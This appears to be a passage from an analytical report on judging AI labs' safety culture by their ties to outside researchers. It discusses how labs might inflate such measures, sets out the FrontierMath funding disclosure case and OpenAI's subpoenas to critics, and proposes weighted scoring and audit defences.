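| Incident disclosure | Share of known incidents that the lab was first to disclose | A lab with more outside testers will have more known incidents, so a raw count would mislead |
| Kept commitments | Share of promises due that quarter that the lab kept, with weakened promises listed separately | A lab that promises nothing can't break a promise |

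Time with outside testers should not count towards the first outcome, because outside testing is already a tie. For each outcome, the assessor would then estimate

*practice*(*i*, *t* + 4) = β × *ties*(*i*, *t*) + γ × *size*(*i*, *t*) + δ × *scrutiny*(*i*, *t*) + *a*(*i*) + *b*(*t*) + error,

where *i* is a lab and *t* is a quarter, so the study compares ties with practice a year later. Headcount can stand for size, and the number of news articles and official investigations for scrutiny. The term *b*(*t*) covers anything that affects all labs in the same quarter, such as a new law. The term *a*(*i*) covers whatever stays constant about a lab.

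A lab's culture probably changes slowly, so including that last term removes the lasting differences between labs that ties are supposed to reveal. The assessor should therefore estimate the equation with and without *a*(*i*). β measures whether labs with more ties behave more safely if the term is left out, and whether a lab behaves more safely after it gains ties if the term is included. Ties could be a good signal even if the effect appeared only without *a*(*i*), although it would then be harder to rule out some other lasting difference between labs as the explanation.

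Nine labs over 14 quarters would produce 126 entries, but far less information than 126 separate labs. If half the variation in practice is between labs and their ties hardly change, the effective number of observations is 126/(1 + 13 × 0.5), or about 17. Using the 16 companies from the White House study would raise that number to about 30, which is enough to detect a correlation of roughly 0.5, but not one as weak as those in the nuclear study.

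The assessor should decide in advance which results would count against ties as a signal. With 30 effective observations, a correlation near zero would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.36 to +0.36. That would rule out a correlation as strong as the 0.77 from the index, but not a weak one. Ties to safety researchers would also look doubtful as a signal if ties to researchers who make models more capable predicted safety practice just as well, because a lab's size or general openness would then be a better explanation.

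The assessor can also check whether ties or better practice came first. If a lab's practice this year predicts its ties next year better than its ties this year predict its practice next year, labs may be adding ties because they have already improved. If labs add ties after a scandal and their practice stays the same, they are probably trying to repair their reputations. To look for this, the assessor can list the ties each lab adds in the six months after a serious incident.

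The most convincing evidence would come from changes in ties that no lab chose. A government institute might lose its budget and stop testing models, or a university might close a programme that had placed researchers at several labs. If safety practice worsened at the labs that lost these ties but not at others, the ties themselves were probably helping. If practice stayed the same, the ties could still have been a sign of good culture, because losing an outside partner doesn't immediately change a lab's priorities.

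The best time to collect the data is before the Illinois audits begin in 2028. Once every large lab has an auditor, having one will no longer distinguish labs that take safety seriously from those that don't.

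## How labs can inflate the measures, and how to detect it

Ties can stop being informative once labs know that someone is counting them. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which in the popular version by Strathern (1997) holds that a measure stops working well once people treat it as a target. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that the economist Charles Goodhart proposed the law in 1975, after central banks in several countries had turned monetary measures into targets. In most cases, the measure's relationship with inflation then broke down.

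The damage from inflating a measure depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the damage is worst when extreme gaps are fairly common. They call Goodhart's law "weak" when raising the measure further doesn't advance the goal, and "strong" when it harms the goal. An example of the strong law would be a safety team that spends 100 days a year organising workshops to raise its score, and so has 100 fewer days to support outside testers.

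Their proof assumed that the gap between the measure and the goal is independent of the goal. That is unlikely for labs, because the least open ones have the most reason to pad their scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption and found the same kind of effect, as long as extreme values of both the goal and the gap are rare. Raw counts of co-author links don't meet this condition, because a few very large papers can dominate them. Capping how much any single tie can add to a score is therefore a sensible precaution.

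A measure can also become misleading without anyone cheating. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes how a valid score can "wear off" when developers build new systems to do well on it, because those systems no longer resemble the ones researchers used to validate it. At a lab, a manager with a target of 50 fellows might sincerely come to prefer projects that fit into a month. The figures would look the same if the manager had meant to deceive, so an assessor should report the pattern without assuming a motive. Asking for more detail can help, because a lab that didn't intend to mislead has little reason to refuse.

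### Cheap ways to raise each measure

In the table below, "possible" means the way a measure works would allow the method, and "documented" means the parties themselves have described a case of it.

| Measure | Cheap way to improve it | Trace | Check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint papers | Add an outsider's name to a large paper | Many joint papers, but little co-authorship weight with outsiders | Ask the outsider what they did | Possible |
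| Placements | Run many short fellowships without internal access | Number of fellows rises faster than person-months | Report person-months at each level of access | Possible |
| Credits | Announce large grants at list price | Announced sum far exceeds usage | Ask how much recipients used | Possible |
| Grants | Announce one pledge twice | Same payer and recipient, similar sums | Match announcements to payments in the recipient's accounts | Possible |
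| Events | Sponsor a workshop and choose the guests | No critics of the lab on the programme | Compare similar events that the lab did not sponsor | Possible |
| Pre-release tests | Give a friendly evaluator a narrow test | Clean results on few subjects | Ask what the evaluator wanted to test | Possible |
| Testers' independence | Keep the lab's funding or data access secret | Late changes to a paper's acknowledgements | Ask the tester about funding, ownership and access | Documented (FrontierMath) |

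If a lab publishes ten safety papers, each by 39 of its staff, and adds one outsider to each, its share of papers with an outside author goes from 0% to 100%. Under Newman's weighting, however, ties to outsiders make up only 5% of the total co-authorship weight. This discrepancy is a reason to ask what the outsiders contributed, but it doesn't prove padding, because one outsider may have supplied the main idea.

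Fellowships are just as easy to divide. A lab that replaces 30 four-month fellowships with 120 one-month ones has four times as many fellows but still provides 120 person-months. A lab can also offer more credits than recipients will use. If a researcher typically uses $800 of credits, raising the offer from $1,000 to $10,000 multiplies the announced sum by ten, while the lab's cost stays at about $480 under the earlier assumptions.

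Assessors can also double count by mistake. An assessor who saw OpenAI's donation to the Alignment Project given as $7.5 million in one announcement and £5.6 million in another could enter it twice.

The absence of critics from an event is informative only if the event is fairly large. If a fifth of the researchers in a field have published something damaging about a lab, a random list of 30 speakers has about a 0.1% chance of including none of them. For a list of 10 speakers, the chance is 11%.

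A narrow test can miss serious faults even if nobody has rigged it. Suppose a model has serious faults in 2 of 10 areas and the evaluator may test only 3 areas. An evaluator who picks the 3 at random has a 47% chance of missing both faults. If the lab picks them and knows where the faults are, it can make sure the evaluator misses both. Testing 8 areas at random would cut the chance of missing both to about 2%. OpenAI set narrow terms for the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, but a company can also do that out of haste or legal caution.

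### Who knew about FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a well-documented case of a test that looked more independent of a lab than it was. The nonprofit Epoch AI uses its very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems to test AI models. FrontierMath measures mathematical ability rather than safety, so it would not normally count as a safety tie.

| Date | What the public could know | What OpenAI and Epoch AI knew |
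|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch AI had created a benchmark of unpublished problems | OpenAI had commissioned it, and Epoch AI had asked for permission to disclose this |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI's new model, o3, had scored about 25%, and OpenAI had given "support" for the benchmark | OpenAI owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's ownership and access, and the contract's limits on disclosure | The price, which neither had published |

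A contractor publicized the arrangement in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI until an acknowledgement in its fifth version, which appeared on the day OpenAI announced o3. According to the contractor, many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's role, although they had signed confidentiality agreements and taken precautions against leaks.

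Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in reply. He said that the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to the data, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians that a lab was paying, but not which one. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later added that the contract would have allowed it to tell all of them that an AI company was the sponsor. OpenAI's terms therefore explain why Epoch AI didn't tell the public, but Epoch AI was partly responsible for what its contributors didn't know.

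OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and had the solutions to all but a planned set of 50, for which it would get only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

The parties also had to explain what OpenAI had done with its access. Besiroglu said there was a verbal agreement not to train models on the problems. Commenters wanted it in writing, though one of the mathematicians doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI kept to it. Others pointed out that a company can benefit without training on the problems, by testing many small versions of a model on them and keeping whatever changes help. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s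 critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reported that OpenAI itself had not yet answered a question about this.

Besiroglu cited the 50 withheld solutions as a safeguard that let Epoch AI verify models' abilities independently. But at about the same time, Epoch AI's lead mathematician wrote that his team was still developing that set, so the safeguard was not yet in place when OpenAI announced o3's score. He also wrote that the team had not verified the score, although he personally believed it.

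Later results give some reassurance. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports on an extra-hard set of 48 problems. OpenAI has the solutions to 28 of them, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 5 of the 20 withheld problems (25%) and 3 of the 28 that OpenAI had (11%), so access gave it no visible advantage. However, eight solved problems are too few to rule out an advantage, and the results are for a later model than o3.

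The secrecy was deliberate, since the contract required it, but that doesn't show that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone about o3, because companies often keep commissions quiet before a product launch. An assessor could still have noticed the change in the acknowledgements by spending a few minutes comparing versions of the paper.

A commercial tie can compromise a test's independence but also improve the test. Epoch AI now states on FrontierMath's current page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to part of it. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed the 42% of problems that contained errors. Its work with OpenAI that year included an audit of FrontierMath's data, which may have helped find the errors.

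### Subpoenas to critics

A count of friendly ties omits anything unfriendly that a lab does to outsiders. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed documents from nonprofits that had criticised it. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* reported at least seven recipients, including the Future of Life Institute. The subpoenas would not have lowered OpenAI's tie count, which would have risen a few months later when the company promised money to the Alignment Project.

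One recipient was Encode, a nonprofit with three staff that supported SB 53, California's transparency law for large AI companies. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy served him at home while legislators were debating the bill. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly criticized OpenAI's conduct in this case, reproduced the nine requests in *OpenAI #15*. Most were about Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, or his attempt to buy the company, but one was for the names of all Encode's funders, and another was for all documents about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI. Calvin said that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it, and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

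Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief in support of Musk without fully disclosing its funding. He said OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was involved, and that subpoenas were a routine way to find out. He described the demand for "all" documents as standard wording that lawyers on both sides narrow, and denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. In the same statement, he used OpenAI's ties to outside testers to answer the complaint about its treatment of outside critics, pointing out that it was one of the few labs that test their models with the American and British government institutes.

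Kwon's account explains the questions about Musk better than the one about SB 53. It also fits Encode better than the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had organised an open letter about OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI had demanded the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and former employees. Johnston said neither he nor his group had taken part in the Musk case. Kwon answered that the group had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring, and that this raised questions about who was funding the group.

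Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, reported that a federal magistrate judge in the Musk case had blocked, at least for now, OpenAI's further requests for documents about Musk's $97.4 billion bid and any part Meta played in it. That ruling does not settle whether the subpoenas to nonprofits were proper.

A record of ties may describe the culture of a lab's safety team better than that of the whole company, because research staff build most of the ties to safety researchers, whereas lawyers and lobbyists deal with the lab's critics. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, praised the company's work on monitoring models' reasoning but condemned its policy tactics as dishonest and intimidating. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly of the company's conduct that "this doesn't seem great", though he agreed that Musk was out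 to get the company.

The Future of Life Institute has an indicator for companies' treatment of whistleblowers, and it criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. It has no indicator devoted to the treatment of outside critics. Adding one would raise a conflict of interest. The institute itself received a subpoena, and Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, was on the panel that graded the companies in 2026, although OpenAI still came second overall.

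### Doubling a score for $40,000

Suppose a lab has ten ties worth one point each, for a score of 10. It then doubles its score to 20 by adding ten more ties for $40,000: five credit grants of $1,000 each, two sponsored workshops at $10,000 each, a $15,000 test by a friendly firm, and two outside names on large papers, which cost nothing.

An assessor can instead multiply three ratings for each tie:

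- Cost is 1 if the tie would be hard to accept for a lab with a lot to hide, 0.5 if it would be somewhat hard, and 0.1 if any lab could easily afford it.
- Control is 1 if the outsider can publish or speak freely, 0.5 if the lab has to approve, and 0 if the lab decides what comes out.
- Effect is 1 if a dated record links the result to a decision by the lab, and 0.2 if there is no such record.

| Tie | Number | Cost | Control | Effect | Total |
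|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original ties** | | | | | |
| Researcher with inside access | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Pre-release tests | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Joint experiments | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Credit grants | 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| **Added ties** | | | | | |
| Credit grants | 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Names on large papers | 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Workshops with chosen guests | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
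| Narrow test, lab's summary only | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The weighted score rises from 2.23 to 2.35, a gain of 5% instead of 100%. Multiplying the ratings matters as much as choosing them. If the assessor averaged the three ratings for each tie, the score would rise from 5.6 to 8.6, a gain of 54%, because a credit grant would earn points for the recipient's freedom to publish even though the grant costs the lab almost nothing.

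Labs could inflate the effect rating too, by crediting outsiders with decisions the labs had already made. The assessor should ask the outsider to confirm what changed and when. The rating could also penalise a lab whose model is good enough to pass an outside test, because the lab then has nothing to change. To avoid this, the assessor can give full marks if the lab wrote down before the test which results would stop the release. The decision to go ahead then depended on the test as much as a decision to delay would have.

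### Defences and their costs

Random audits make it risky for a lab to claim false ties. Suppose a lab lists 40 ties, of which 8 are false or overstated. An assessor who checks 5 at random has a 69% chance of catching at least one, and checking 10 raises the chance to 92%. If only 2 of the 40 are false, checking 10 gives just a 44% chance of catching at least one. The assessor should therefore always check the ties that contribute most to the score and choose the rest of the sample at random.

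Outside researchers would do much of the work of confirming the details. A group of five people with ties to six labs, answering four assessors twice a year, would complete 48 forms a year. At three hours each, that is 144 hours, or nearly a month of full-time work for one person. A single public page that every assessor can consult would take far less work.

Epoch AI's *Our funding* is a useful model for disclosure. It lists the nonprofit's work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic by year, commits it to disclosing sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, and discloses that it invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. But it doesn't give the value of the companies' contracts, and it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. If other groups copied that threshold, a lab could keep a $50,000 relationship undisclosed by splitting it into two $25,000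 contracts. Applying the threshold to each company's yearly total would prevent this.

Reports from outsiders are less useful when a contract forbids them to speak, as Epoch AI's did in 2024. One commenter on the FrontierMath post suggested asking standard questions with three permitted answers: yes, no and "can't reply". If someone had asked Epoch AI in November 2024 whether any AI company had access to the solutions, "can't reply" would have been enough to prompt further questions. This defence probably gives the most benefit for the effort, because it takes a few minutes and doesn't require anyone to break a contract. A researcher who depends on a lab's goodwill may still be nervous about answering "can't reply", so assessors should ask every group the same questions routinely.

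The record should include negative ties, such as lawsuits, subpoenas, threats and withdrawn access, along with the supporting document, the company's explanation and the outcome. These are better kept in a separate column than subtracted from the score, because nobody knows how to weigh a subpoena against a fellowship. Filling in this column takes the assessor time and invites disputes, since a legal demand can be legitimate and an aggrieved researcher can exaggerate. The column will also miss quieter acts, such as not renewing a researcher's access, which may leave the researcher with no evidence to show.

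Changing the indicators between rounds makes it harder for labs to prepare for a particular measure. The Future of Life Institute instead kept 35 indicators from its previous edition and added two, so that readers could follow companies over time. An assessor could combine the two approaches by keeping a fixed core and drawing, say, 3 extra checks from a published list of 12 after the evidence deadline. A lab that prepared for only 3 of the 12 would have a 1 in 220 chance of having chosen all three that were drawn. But the extra checks wouldn't show trends, and labs with poor results could blame the draw.

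These defences could discourage real collaboration. A lab may decide that a three-week visit isn't worth an audit, a public form and a possible entry in the negative column. A student may turn down $1,000 in credits to avoid the paperwork. Assessors can spare the student that paperwork by giving no points for small credit grants, since labs then have no reason to inflate them and nobody needs to check them.
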